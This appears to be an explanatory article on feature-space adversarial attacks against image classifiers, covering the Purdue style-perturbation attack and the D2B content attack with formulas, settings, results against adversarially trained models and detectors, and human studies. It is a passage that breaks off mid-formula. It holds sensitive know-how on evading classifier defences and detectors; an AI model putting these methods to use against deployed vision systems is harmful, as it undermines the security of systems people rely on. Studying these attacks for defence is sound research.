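# Feature-space adversarial attacks by Qiuling Xu, Guanhong Tao and colleagues: perturbing image style and content

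## Adversarial examples and the limits of pixel bounds before 2020

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it while a person still sees the original content. Typically, an attacker slightly changes the pixel values of a photograph that a classifier labels correctly, and the classifier then gives the altered copy a wrong label, often with high confidence. Most research allows the attacker to change each pixel by only a small amount. Feature-space attacks instead limit the change in a neural network's activations, the numbers its units output for a given image. A modest change in activations can correspond to a very large change in pixels, so a defence against small pixel changes may not help at all.

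Two such attacks came from Purdue University. In *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack by Style Perturbation*, Xu, Tao and colleagues (2021) altered an image's style, such as how vivid its colours are or how sharp its outlines are. In *Bounded Adversarial Attack on Deep Content Features*, Xu, Tao and Zhang (2022) altered an image's local content, meaning shapes and small patterns. The style paper appeared at AAAI, a general AI conference, and the content paper at CVPR, a computer-vision conference.

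Qiuling Xu is first author of both papers and Guanhong Tao second. Xu was a doctoral student at Purdue under Xiangyu Zhang, according to Xu's personal page (Xu, 2022). Zhang is last author of the CVPR paper and of the AAAI paper as published. Siyuan Cheng worked only on the style attack and was listed last in its preprint, *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2020). Tao had worked on defenses before either attack, and Purdue University's *Publications* page for Tao lists two detectors of adversarial inputs, from 2018 and 2019. Tao is now an assistant professor at Utah, where the University of Utah's *Faculty* list gives Tao's research interests as machine learning and computer security. On the Future of Life Institute's profile page, *Guanhong Tao*, Tao explains caring about AI existential safety by saying that AI is being put into real systems, some of them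 critical, and that people have to validate and verify those systems, as they do conventional software, to prevent malicious manipulation and catastrophic consequences.

### The attacker's problem

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a correctly classified image and searched for the smallest change that would make the network output a label of their choosing. They found a change that was hard to see for every image and every network they studied. Random noise is much less effective. On handwritten digits, tailored changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (pixels run from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero, while Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but left the classifier right about half the time. Many of the altered images also fooled networks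 with a different design or different training data, so an attacker may not need access to the target network.

Later researchers mostly turned the problem round. They fix how far the image may move and ask for the most damaging move within that distance:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its true label, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $\delta$ the perturbation. The loss $L$ grows as the model puts less probability on the true label. The permitted perturbations form an $\ell_p$ ball of radius $\epsilon$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, $\epsilon$ limits the largest change to any single value. Under $\ell_2$, it limits the overall size of the perturbation, measured as the square root of the summed squares of the changes. An untargeted attacker accepts any wrong label and solves the problem as written. A targeted attacker wants one particular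 wrong label and minimises the loss for that label instead.

A common setting limits the $\ell_\infty$ distance to $\epsilon = 8/255$. On a scale from 0 to 255, a red value of 120 can then change to anything between 112 and 128. All 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image can change this much at once. If each changes by the full 8, the $\ell_2$ distance is about 12.2, measured with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1.

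*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple argument for why such small changes suffice. Consider a unit that computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average size $m$. If every input moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$. With the figures above and an average weight of 0.01, the sum grows by about 47, although no pixel moves by more than about 3 per cent of its range. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks are close enough to linear for the same effect to occur. Their one-step attack, which adds $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$ to the image, made one network misclassify 89.4% of altered digits at $\epsilon = 0.25$.

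Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took the same step many times in small portions. Their basic iterative method (BIM) is

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)\right)\right\}$$

where $\alpha$ was one grey level, and the clipping pulls any value that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to the edge. For $\epsilon = 8$ their rule gives ten steps. A pixel at 120 whose gradient stays positive reaches 128 at the eighth step and stays there.

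Projected gradient descent (PGD) works the same way, except that its standard version starts from a random point inside the ball. Xu and colleagues preferred BIM as a baseline for their content attack because they found that the random start raises the success rate slightly but makes the perturbation appreciably easier to see. BIM and PGD are both white-box attacks, meaning the attacker can compute gradients through the target model.

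### Defences inside the ball

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from above, and PGD solves it approximately for each training image. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, their network trained at $\epsilon = 8$ (that is, 8/255) classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The resistance was therefore partial, and accuracy on clean images was lower than the 95.2% reached with ordinary training.

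Mądry and colleagues also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone. The conjecture covers only attacks inside the ball. They acknowledged this and called more comprehensive notions of perceptual similarity an important direction for future research.

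Detectors try to flag suspicious inputs without changing the classifier. One that the Purdue group later tested, *The Odds are Odd* by Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), adds random noise to an image and measures how the activations in the network's penultimate layer respond, which differs between adversarial and clean images. According to Xu and colleagues, it caught over 99% of PGD images on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, observed that any fixed attack produces a fixed distribution of images, which a defender can learn to recognise. An attacker who knows the defence can instead adapt the attack to it, and Carlini and Wagner had already broken many published detectors this way.

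Certified defences prove that, for a given image, no perturbation within a stated bound changes the model's answer, whatever method the attacker uses. Xu, Tao and Zhang (2020), in *D2B*, the preprint of the content attack, stressed that much of this work assumes a small bound. The proof does not cover larger perturbations, so a certificate at 2/255 does not extend to a copy in which even one pixel has changed by 3/255.

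### What the norm is a proxy for

The $\ell_\infty$ norm matters only as a proxy for the condition that a person would not notice the change. Xu and colleagues explain that some such condition is necessary because otherwise the altered image could simply be a different picture, and an error on it would not be surprising.

The original argument for $\ell_\infty$ bounds was narrower, and sound. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that an 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should ignore changes smaller than that. Researchers then moved to bounds of 8 or 16 levels, where this argument no longer applies and visibility has to be judged by eye. Kurakin and colleagues kept to 16 or less because people would perceive such changes only as slight noise, if at all, but Xu and colleagues print a BIM image at 16/255 and judge its perturbation visible.

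The more serious problem is that pixel distance is an unreliable measure of perceived difference. According to *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), closeness in an $\ell_p$ norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives two examples. A slight rotation produces a large distance even though people barely notice it, and removing a few important edges can change what people see while the distance stays small.

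Colour changes are the most relevant case for the style attack. Adding 30 levels of red to every pixel of the 224-by-224 image makes it look a little warmer. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is 30/255, nearly four times the common bound of 8/255, and the $\ell_2$ distance is about 26, more than double the maximum possible under that bound. Adversarial training or certification at 8/255 would therefore not cover this image, even though few viewers would find it suspicious. Despite such criticism, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still includes a small norm in its definition of adversarial examples.

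One remedy is to measure distance inside a network. Nobody can compute true perceptual distance efficiently, so *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) bounds a learned substitute, which compares two images by their normalised activations and correlates well with human judgements of similarity. The Purdue attacks rest on a related idea. An old objection from Goodfellow and colleagues is that if a network's representation can place two identical-looking images in entirely different classes, distance in that representation cannot faithfully measure what people see. This problem affects any bound on activations to some extent, so a claim that a feature-space attack is hard to notice needs support from tests with human viewers.

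Gilmer and colleagues doubted that attackers need to go unnoticed. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past an automated copyright filter, but viewers will tolerate cropping or a strange border if they can still watch the fight, so the attacker needs to preserve only the content. In other settings, the input only has to avoid looking suspicious to someone who never saw the original, and a tight pixel bound does not describe either situation.

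### Earlier attacks without a pixel bound

By 2020 several groups had dropped the pixel bound, and the Purdue papers compare their own attacks with a number of these "unrestricted" ones. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing such attacks on human viewers, credits Hosseini and Poovendran with the first that works by changing colour. Their method, in *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (2018), converts the image to the HSV colour space, which separates hue and saturation from brightness ("value"). It then shifts the hue of all pixels by one amount and the saturation by another, and leaves brightness alone so that the object keeps its structure. It finds these shifts by trial and error. For their comparison, Xu and colleagues drew up to 1,000 random shifts per image and kept the first that fooled the model. The method does not check whether the new colours are plausible, so a shift that suits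 a car may turn a lawn purple.

Other attacks from 2018 used generative models. Song and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce realistic images, to make adversarial images from scratch. Stutz, Hein and Schiele encoded an existing image into the compact internal code of a generative model, altered the code and decoded it, a method the Purdue papers call the manifold attack. Xu and colleagues object that Song's method gives little control over its output, and that the manifold attack disturbs an object's essential features along with its incidental ones.

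The semantic attack of Bhattad and colleagues (2020) is the closest rival, with one version that alters colour and another that alters texture. The colour version uses a network trained to colourise pictures from hints about which colour belongs where. The attacker adjusts the hints until the recoloured picture fools the classifier. According to *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021), this version picks out clusters of colour in the image and perturbs those with relatively high entropy, which makes it more selective than a uniform shift. *Natural Color Fool* (2022) describes the texture version as infusing the image with the texture of another. Bhattad and colleagues argued against restricting the space of changes, but Xu and colleagues consider this a weakness because an attack without limits cannot reliably avoid unrealistic images. Although Xu and colleagues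 are describing a competing method, they are right that an attack without a pixel bound needs another way to keep the picture believable.

### Style as channel statistics

The Purdue group drew on style transfer, which repaints one picture in the manner of another, such as a portrait photograph in the manner of van Gogh. In their account, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2016) started from white noise and adjusted it until its content features matched one picture and its style features another. This was slow, so other researchers replaced the search with trained networks, at first for a single fixed style. Huang and Belongie (2017) then introduced adaptive instance normalisation, a fast method for arbitrary styles.

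It relies on how convolutional networks store an image. An inner layer outputs a stack of grids, or channels, and each channel records how strongly some pattern is present at each position. For a channel $B_c$ of height $H$ and width $W$, the mean and standard deviation are

$$\mu(B_c) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w} B_{hwc}, \qquad \sigma(B_c) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\left(B_{hwc}-\mu(B_c)\right)^2}$$

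Huang and Belongie treat these two numbers, across all channels, as the style. Neither depends on where in the image anything is. The individual activations do, and they carry the content. To give picture $p$ the style of picture $q$, the method replaces each channel of $p$ with

$$B^{o}_c = \sigma(B^q_c)\,\frac{B^p_c-\mu(B^p_c)}{\sigma(B^p_c)}+\mu(B^q_c)$$

and a decoder, a second network trained for the purpose, turns the resulting activations back into pixels.

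Suppose a channel of the portrait holds four activations, 2, 2, 6 and 6, with mean 4 and standard deviation 2, and the matching channel of the painting has mean 10 and standard deviation 1. The formula yields 9, 9, 11 and 11. The same positions are still high and low, so the face stays where it was, but the overall level and contrast now come from the painting. The style attack uses the same formula without a painting. Instead, an optimiser picks the new means and standard deviations to make a classifier fail.

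## The style attack, 2020 to 2021

Xu and colleagues published the AAAI paper in May 2021, about a year after the preprint. It starts from a hypothesis about what classifiers learn. During training, a network picks up many features, some that describe the object itself and others, such as its style, that are secondary. If the network relies too heavily on the secondary features, an attacker can change them, and people will hardly notice because they pay little attention to such features.

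A better-known hypothesis along these lines comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They attribute adversarial examples to patterns that predict the label but are brittle and mean nothing to people. To test this, they gave each adversarial image the wrong label its attacker had aimed for and trained a new network on these images. The new network did reasonably well on ordinary test images, so the perturbations must have carried real information about the classes. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reproduced this finding but argue that the hypothesis explains only some adversarial examples. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and checked whether each adversarial image also changed the copies' outputs. Under weak attacks,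 a sizeable share did not, which means those images depended on a quirk of one particular set of weights. Stronger attacks mostly altered features that the copies shared.

It is doubtful that style is among the features that matter most. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one kind of visual cue at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. A standard ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, kept 80% of its accuracy after a filter smoothed away texture. It kept only 28% after they cut each picture into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape, a part of content rather than style. People kept 76% of their accuracy on the shuffled pictures. But the style attack doesn't require a classifier to rely heavily on style. It searches for the style change that hurts the classifier most, and that change may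 still cause a wrong answer in a classifier that relies mainly on shape.

### Definition and threat model

Xu and colleagues define a feature-space attack with three functions. An encoder $f$ turns the image into activations at an inner layer, a perturbation function $a$ from a permitted set $\mathbb{A}$ alters them, and a decoder $f^{-1}$ turns the altered activations back into an image. The attacker looks for the most damaging permitted function:

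$$\max_{a\in\mathbb{A}} L_M\left[f^{-1}(a(f(x))),\,y\right]$$

where $L_M$ is the loss of the target classifier $M$. The encoder and decoder must each meet what Xu and colleagues call a wellness condition. For the encoder, there has to be some classifier $g$ that works from the activations alone and is right with probability at least $1-\delta_1$. This is easy to arrange, since anyone can cut a good classifier in two, use the first part as $f$ and the second as $g$. For the decoder, every permitted change has to survive the trip through pixels:

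$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(f^{-1}(B_a))-B_a\|_2\le\delta_2,\qquad B_a=a(f(x))$$

Encoding the finished image again should produce roughly the activations the attacker chose. Otherwise, the decoder might discard the change meant to fool the classifier.

Xu and colleagues add that the decoder can always restore an unaltered image if $\mathbb{A}$ includes making no change. But the condition guarantees only that the restored image has nearly the same activations as the original. Its pixels may still differ considerably, as they do on ImageNet.

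A pixel attack is the special case in which the encoder and decoder return their inputs unchanged and $\mathbb{A}$ contains every addition of a $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon$. The decoding error is then zero, $M$ itself serves as $g$, and the formula becomes the ordinary pixel-bounded problem. The definition is too broad to ensure that people will overlook the change. Whether they do depends on the choice of $\mathbb{A}$, just as it depends on the norm and its bound in a pixel attack.

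The attacker supplies an ordinary image and doesn't alter the network's activations while it runs. The style attack and PGD are both white-box attacks, but to prepare images for the style attack, Xu and colleagues also trained a decoder on the target's training set. The encoder is easier to obtain because they used the early layers of VGG-19, an existing image classifier that need not be related to the target.

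### Training the decoder

Training uses pairs of images from the same class, say two photographs of spaniels, $x_p$ and $x_q$. The encoder computes activations for both. Adaptive instance normalisation then gives each channel of the first image the mean and standard deviation of the matching channel of the second, and the decoder turns the combined activations $B^o$ into a new image $x_r$. Two losses measure how well it did:

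$$L_{\text{content}}=\|f(x_r)-B^o\|_2$$

$$L_{\text{style}}=\sum_{i}\|\mu(\phi_i(x_q))-\mu(\phi_i(x_r))\|_2+\sum_{i}\|\sigma(\phi_i(x_q))-\sigma(\phi_i(x_r))\|_2$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the output of the encoder's layer $i$. The content loss measures how far the new image's encoding is from the activations it was decoded from. The style loss compares the new image's channel statistics with those of the second spaniel. It uses four layers for ImageNet and two for CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Training lowers the sum of the two losses.

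Because the second image is another photograph and not a painting, the decoder learns how real pictures of a thing vary. Xu and colleagues assume that two images of one class share their content and differ only in style. This is a loose assumption, since one spaniel may be asleep on a sofa while the other runs across a lawn. Only averages and spreads pass from the second image to the first, so the running pose does not carry over, but some of the lawn's green may.

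### Two ways of changing the style

During the attack itself the encoder and decoder stay fixed, and an optimiser adjusts only the style features. In the version that Xu and colleagues use by default, feature augmentation, it multiplies each channel's standard deviation by one factor and its mean by another:

$$a(B)_{h,w,c}=e^{\tau^\sigma_c}\,(B_{h,w,c}-\mu_{B_c})+e^{\tau^\mu_c}\,\mu_{B_c},\qquad |\tau^\sigma_c|,\,|\tau^\mu_c|\le\epsilon$$

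The bound $\epsilon$ applies to the logarithms of the factors. For untargeted attacks $\epsilon=\ln 1.5$, so each factor lies between two-thirds and 1.5. For targeted attacks $\epsilon=\ln 2$, so the range widens to between one-half and 2.

For example, a channel with activations 2, 4 and 6 has a mean of 4 and deviations of −2, 0 and 2. If the optimiser multiplies the spread by 1.5 and the mean by 0.8, the deviations become −3, 0 and 3 around a new mean of 3.2, and the activations become 0.2, 3.2 and 6.2. The attack preserves content in the sense that the activations keep their order and relative spacing.

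If the optimiser had cut the mean by the full third that the bound allows, the first activation would have been about −0.33. No image can produce that value, because the encoder's last step replaces every negative number with zero, so the decoder can only approximate it. This is one reason to keep the content loss during the attack. The optimiser minimises it together with the adversarial loss, which rewards a wrong answer. Xu and colleagues found that PGD's method of stepping by the sign of the gradient made the content loss too large, so they clip the gradient and pass it to Adam, a standard optimiser. On ImageNet, the optimiser chooses 1,024 numbers, two for each of 512 channels, whereas the image has 150,528 pixel values.

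The other version, feature interpolation, takes its styles from $k$ prototype images that the attacker supplies. It standardises each channel, then applies weighted averages of the prototypes' means and standard deviations, using non-negative weights that sum to one. If two prototypes have channel means of 2 and 10, weights of three-quarters and one-quarter give a mean of 4. The same weights apply to every channel, so the result is a blend of styles from real images. Augmentation is less constrained and may produce a combination that no photograph has. Xu and colleagues report that the two versions perform similarly and that both produce realistic images.

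They also changed the means and the standard deviations separately. The means mostly affect the background and the overall colour tone. The standard deviations affect relative colour and the shape of the object, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the attack changes only secondary features. A shallow encoder mainly alters colour, while a deeper one also alters outlines and textures.

### Results against hardened models

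Xu and colleagues attacked five defences. One was the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues. Three others were TRADES (Zhang and colleagues), a variant of adversarial training that manages the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness; Adaption (Song and colleagues), which adds domain adaptation to adversarial training; and Pixel-DP (Lecuyer and colleagues), a certified defence based on differential privacy. The fifth, used on ImageNet, was feature denoising, which Xie, Wu and colleagues presented in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018). They had found that a faint pixel perturbation grows into strong spurious activations deeper in the network, so they added blocks that smooth the activations and trained the whole network on PGD images with pixel changes of up to 16 levels.

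The table gives the percentage of images each model classified correctly. "Decoded only" means the image went through the encoder and decoder with no style change.

| Defence | Dataset | Clean | Decoded only | PGD | Style attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaption | SVHN | 84.84 | 84.81 | 52.84 | 2.56 |
| Mądry | CIFAR-10 | 77.84 | 77.35 | 41.43 | 7.05 |
| TRADES | CIFAR-10 | 84.97 | 84.01 | 54.02 | 8.64 |
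| Pixel-DP | CIFAR-10 | 44.3 | 50.0 | 30.7 | 0.0 |
| Feature denoising, targeted | ImageNet | 61.25 | 64.68 | 42.60 | 11.41 |
| Feature denoising, untargeted | ImageNet | 61.25 | 64.00 | 12.50 | 1.25 |

Decoding alone never lowers accuracy by more than one percentage point and sometimes raises it, so the change of style causes the errors. Under the style attack, accuracy falls to 12% or less for all five models. The ImageNet model does no better with five guesses per image, as its top-5 accuracy also falls to 1.25%, from 78.12%.

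The 1.25% figure needs the most context, because Xie and colleagues trained and tested their network only against targeted attacks. Untargeted PGD had already reduced its accuracy to 12.50%, and judging by the distances in the appendix, it did so with changes of about 8 levels, half of what the network had trained on. The targeted results are a fairer test. Accuracy under targeted PGD matches the 42.6% that Xie and colleagues published for a 2,000-step attack, and the style attack reduces it to 11.41%. These results still don't show which attack is stronger, because there is no common unit for comparing a factor of 2 on channel statistics with 16 levels of pixel change. Xu and colleagues say they are not claiming superiority, only that the feature space needs its own defences.

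### Results against detectors

The noise-based detector from the previous section relies on a weakness of ordinary attacks. According to *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019), these attacks fit their perturbations so closely to one image that random noise partly undoes them, and the network's scores move back towards the true class. The paper reports a false-alarm rate of about 1% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

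In the rerun by Xu and colleagues, the detector again flagged over 99% of PGD images. On CIFAR-10 it flagged only 0.04% of style-attacked images, less than the 0.95% of untouched images it flagged by mistake. On ImageNet it flagged 25.30% of style-attacked images and 19.20% of clean ones. That six-point gap is of little use to a defender, but the result is harder to interpret because the detector was not working as its designers had described. Roth and colleagues had not published their ImageNet settings, and Xu and colleagues could not tune the false-alarm rate any lower.

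Xu and colleagues got past this detector without adapting the attack to it. They found this surprising because the detector examines activations near the network's output and should, in theory, detect a change in features. A style change affects the whole picture consistently, so a little noise may not undo it. Pixel-bounded attacks can evade the detector too. In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) kept pixel changes within 8/255 and shaped their images so that the network's scores, with and without noise, matched those of genuine images. The detector caught fewer than 2.2% of these images, even with a 5% false-alarm rate allowed.

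The other detector comes from *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018). At each layer, it finds the training images whose activations are closest to those of the input, and it gives the network's answer a low credibility score if their labels disagree with it. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, it detected 5.42% of style-attacked images and 11.32% of PGD images. On a smaller network, the rates were 1.95% and 3.92%. The detector barely worked even against PGD, missing almost nine in ten images on the ResNet-18, though Xu and colleagues emphasise that the style attack halves the detection rate. Papernot and McDaniel had tested it on adversarial images of digits, house numbers and traffic signs, but not on CIFAR-10, and Xu and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for it.

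### Whether people notice

In the main human study, 110 people, an average of ten for each of eleven attack strengths, completed a test of 50 image pairs. Each pair showed an original photograph and its style-attacked version for three seconds, and viewers chose the one that looked real. On average they chose the attacked image 41.9% of the time, where 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart. Xu and colleagues conclude that the attack is largely imperceptible.

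The average covers every strength, including a factor of 1, which is no attack (47.8%). At a factor of 1.5, the default for untargeted attacks and the strength behind the untargeted results above, viewers chose the attacked image only 35.8% of the time. A weaker attack is enough against an undefended network. At a factor of 1.25, a plain ResNet-50 was already down to 14% accuracy, and viewers chose the attacked image 46.0% of the time. With ten viewers per strength, the figures are noisy (the rate was lower, 38.0%, at 1.2), and the study did not go up to the factor of 2 that targeted attacks may use. It was also a demanding test of the attack, since viewers had the original in front of them.

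Xu and colleagues then compared the attacks directly. On the ImageNet model with feature denoising, viewers preferred PGD images to style-attacked ones by 60 to 40, while PGD succeeded on 58% of images and the style attack on 88%. The style attack's higher success rate came with some loss of realism, although Xu and colleagues call the quality comparable. It is unknown how the two would compare at equal success rates.

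The result is much clearer against other attacks without a pixel bound, tested on an undefended ResNet-50. Viewers preferred the style attack to the semantic attack of Bhattad and colleagues by 67 to 33, to the manifold attack by 73 to 27, to the HSV colour shift by 79 to 20, and to an "art attack", which repaints the photograph in the style of an artwork, by 89 to 11. All of these attacks fooled the network every time except the HSV shift, which succeeded 64% of the time. The manifold result deserves the least weight because the attack's inventors had published no suitable settings for ImageNet, so Xu and colleagues had to build a version on their own network structure.

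### How far the images really move

Xu and colleagues emphasize that their images lie far from the originals in pixel space and still look natural. On the ImageNet model with feature denoising, the untargeted attack moves an image by an $\ell_2$ distance of 54.89, against 9.24 for PGD. But encoding and decoding the image without any attack already moves it by 44.67. The largest change to a single pixel is 0.88 of the full range without the attack and 0.86 with it, so on ImageNet the decoder, not the attack, accounts for that change.

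The two distances do not simply subtract. If the decoder's error and the style change point in unrelated directions, the style change on its own has a size of about

$$\sqrt{54.89^2-44.67^2}\approx 32$$

which is still more than three times that of PGD. On CIFAR-10 the decoder is much less to blame. Against the model of Mądry and colleagues, decoding alone moves an image by 1.85 and the full attack by 4.08, compared with 1.51 for PGD. The claim of a large pixel distance therefore holds up, but the ImageNet figures overstate it badly. They do make a different point rather well. Viewers judged images that had only been through the decoder almost as real as the originals, although those images lie far outside any pixel bound that a defence would normally cover.

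Xu and colleagues also claim that the attack moves images no further than PGD does in feature space. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because before measuring they standardise each channel by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which removes the two quantities that the attack alters. With a perfect decoder, the distance would be zero however much the style had changed. The measured distances are close together for untargeted attacks (236 for the style attack, 227 for PGD and 214 for decoding alone), and for targeted attacks the style attack's distance is smaller than PGD's, 283 against 375. These figures are evidence that the content stayed roughly as close to the original as it does under PGD, but they do not show whether the style change was small.

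### Transfer to other networks

On their conference poster, Xu and colleagues report how often images made to fool one network also fooled others. The style attack succeeded on 68% of images against a ResNet variant, compared with 62% for PGD. The respective rates were 60% and 40% against VGG, 48% and 42% against MobileNet, and 52% and 30% against DenseNet. The researchers conclude that the style attack is the better option in a black-box setting, where the attacker cannot see the target's weights.

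The higher rates fit the hypothesis that different networks learn the same secondary features, and Crawford and colleagues found that images which alter shared features transfer better. They also found that PGD images transfer more as the perturbation grows. The poster does not report the strength of either attack, so a larger change to the image could explain some or all of the higher rates. An attacker using the published method would still need the target's training data for the decoder, and someone who cannot see a model's weights often won't have its data either.

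## The content attack, 2020 to 2022

The style attack alters the whole picture, which its inventors came to see as a weakness. In the CVPR paper, Xu and colleagues call such changes "pervasive" and therefore easier to notice. Their preprint gives two examples. The style attack lays a checkerboard pattern over a photograph of a cat, and the semantic attack leaves visible blocks of colour on a barrow in the snow. Their alternative changes content features, which are the individual activations, and limits how much each one can change. The attack then mostly alters parts of the picture that already have detail, such as a dog's fur, and leaves plain areas such as the snow mostly unchanged.

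Xu and colleagues posted the first version in June 2020, about two months after the style preprint and two years before CVPR. They named the attack the Deep Distribution Bounded Attack, or D2B. The preprint contained the main idea and most of the results. The CVPR version added four more rival attacks and a larger human study.

### What the attacker needs

D2B uses an optimiser to change the pixels directly, as BIM does. It has no decoder, so no decoding error adds to the distance between the original and the altered image. D2B is a white-box attack because it needs gradients through the target model. The attacker also needs a reference model, where they measure and limit the activations, and some training images, which show how each of those activations normally varies.

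At every step, the image passes through both networks. The attack combines a loss from the target, which rewards a wrong answer, with a penalty from the reference model for activations that move too far, and uses the gradient of the two together to change the pixels. One network can serve as both target and reference, but Xu and colleagues got the best results with a separate reference model, because some targets have no good place to apply the limits. They tried VGG-16, an older classifier that researchers often use to extract features, and an adversarially trained ResNet-152. The ResNet led to more damaging images, but VGG-16 led to more natural ones, and they used it for the comparisons of visual quality.

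### From a fixed limit to a quantile bound

Their first design applied BIM's fixed limit to the activations. Suppose a neuron's output ranges from 0 to 1,000 over the training images and is 500 for the image under attack. With a limit of 10% of that range, the output can move between 400 and 600, and the attack clips values outside those bounds. The resulting images were noisy, even with a limit of 2%.

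A fixed limit works for pixels because a change of eight levels of red means much the same thing anywhere in the picture. Activations have no common unit, so a change of 1 may be huge for one neuron and trivial for another. Even for a single neuron, a change of 1 can matter a lot when the activation is 0 and very little when it is already 15, far out in the tail of its distribution.

D2B therefore measures change in quantiles. Let $C_i$ be the cumulative distribution of neuron $i$, so that $C_i(y)$ is the share of training images on which its activation is at most $y$. If the activation is $y_i$ for the original image and the allowance is $\epsilon$, the altered image must keep it between

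$$\text{low}_i=C_i^{-1}\left(\max(C_i(y_i)-\epsilon,\,0)\right)\quad\text{and}\quad \text{high}_i=C_i^{-1}\left(\min(C_i(y_i)+\epsilon,\,1)\right)$$

For example, a neuron's activations might follow a standard normal distribution, with each allowed to shift by up to 10 percentile points. An activation of 0 is at the 50th percentile, so it can move as far as the 40th or the 60th, a change of about 0.25 either way. An activation of 2 is near the 98th percentile. It can fall to the 88th, at about 1.16, but it has no upper limit because adding 10 points takes it past 100%. If the attacker uses the measured distribution instead of a normal curve, the upper limit is the largest activation in the training sample. Xu and colleagues accept this looseness at the upper end because they expect a network to be insensitive to such extreme values.

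The allowance is a percentage of the change that BIM causes in the same activations. They ran BIM with a pixel bound of 4% of the range, or about 10 levels (BIM4), and recorded the average largest quantile change. D2B40 allows 40% of that change, D2B10 allows 10%, and so on. On an ordinary ResNet-50, BIM4 moved some activation by 62 to 90 percentage points, depending on the layer, while D2B40 kept the largest move to between 24 and 35 points. Such a move would change the standard normal neuron at 0 by about 0.6 to 1.0, so D2B40 is much less strict than the worked example.

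A quantile measures how unusual an activation is among training images, and its link to what a person sees is a hypothesis. The best evidence for this link is a comparison that varied only the type of limit. The quantile bound always beat the fixed limit on SSIM, an automatic measure of structural similarity between images. Human viewers also preferred the quantile bound at allowances above 20% of BIM4's change, but slightly preferred the fixed limit at smaller ones. Xu and colleagues suspect that this reversal was due to chance in the ratings. Even so, the benefit of quantiles is clear only for stronger attacks.

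### Where to apply the limits

A network layer carries out several operations in turn, such as a convolution, an addition and a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Xu and colleagues call the full set of values after any one operation a plane, and they call the plane where they limit the activations a throttle plane. They look for one whose values roughly follow normal distributions, because the normal distribution has the highest entropy for a given mean and variance. They take high entropy to mean that the values carry more information about the image.

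The outputs of a ReLU are a poor place to apply the limit. If a neuron's value falls from −0.1 to −5, the output stays at 0, so the limit doesn't restrain the change. In the block that Xu and colleagues examined, the average entropy was 5.1 before the ReLU and 4.0 after it, and limits applied after the ReLU led to worse images.

The plane must also cut across every path the data takes. In a ResNet block, data travels along a main path of convolutions and a shortcut that skips them, and the block then adds the two. Values on the main path had the highest entropy, 5.8, but limiting them leaves the shortcut unconstrained, and the attack produced unnatural pictures. The CVPR paper therefore recommends placing the plane after the addition and before the ReLU.

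In the preprint, Xu and colleagues instead rejected the plane just before the ReLU because its values were skewed, and limited the main path and the shortcut separately. The two versions examine blocks at opposite ends of the network, which may explain the disagreement. Their differing advice suggests that an attacker has to inspect each network rather than rely on a general rule. The difference matters little for the human studies, which used VGG-16, a network without shortcuts. For those studies, Xu and colleagues limited three planes at once to control both fine textures and larger outlines.

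### Keeping activations within bounds

The optimiser moves pixels and has no direct control over the activations, so D2B adds a penalty to the loss for each neuron:

$$L_i=k\left[\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(y_i^{\text{adv}}-y_i)}{\text{high}_i-y_i}+\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(y_i-y_i^{\text{adv}})}{y_i-\text{low}_i}\right]^b,\qquad k=10^5,\; b=200$$

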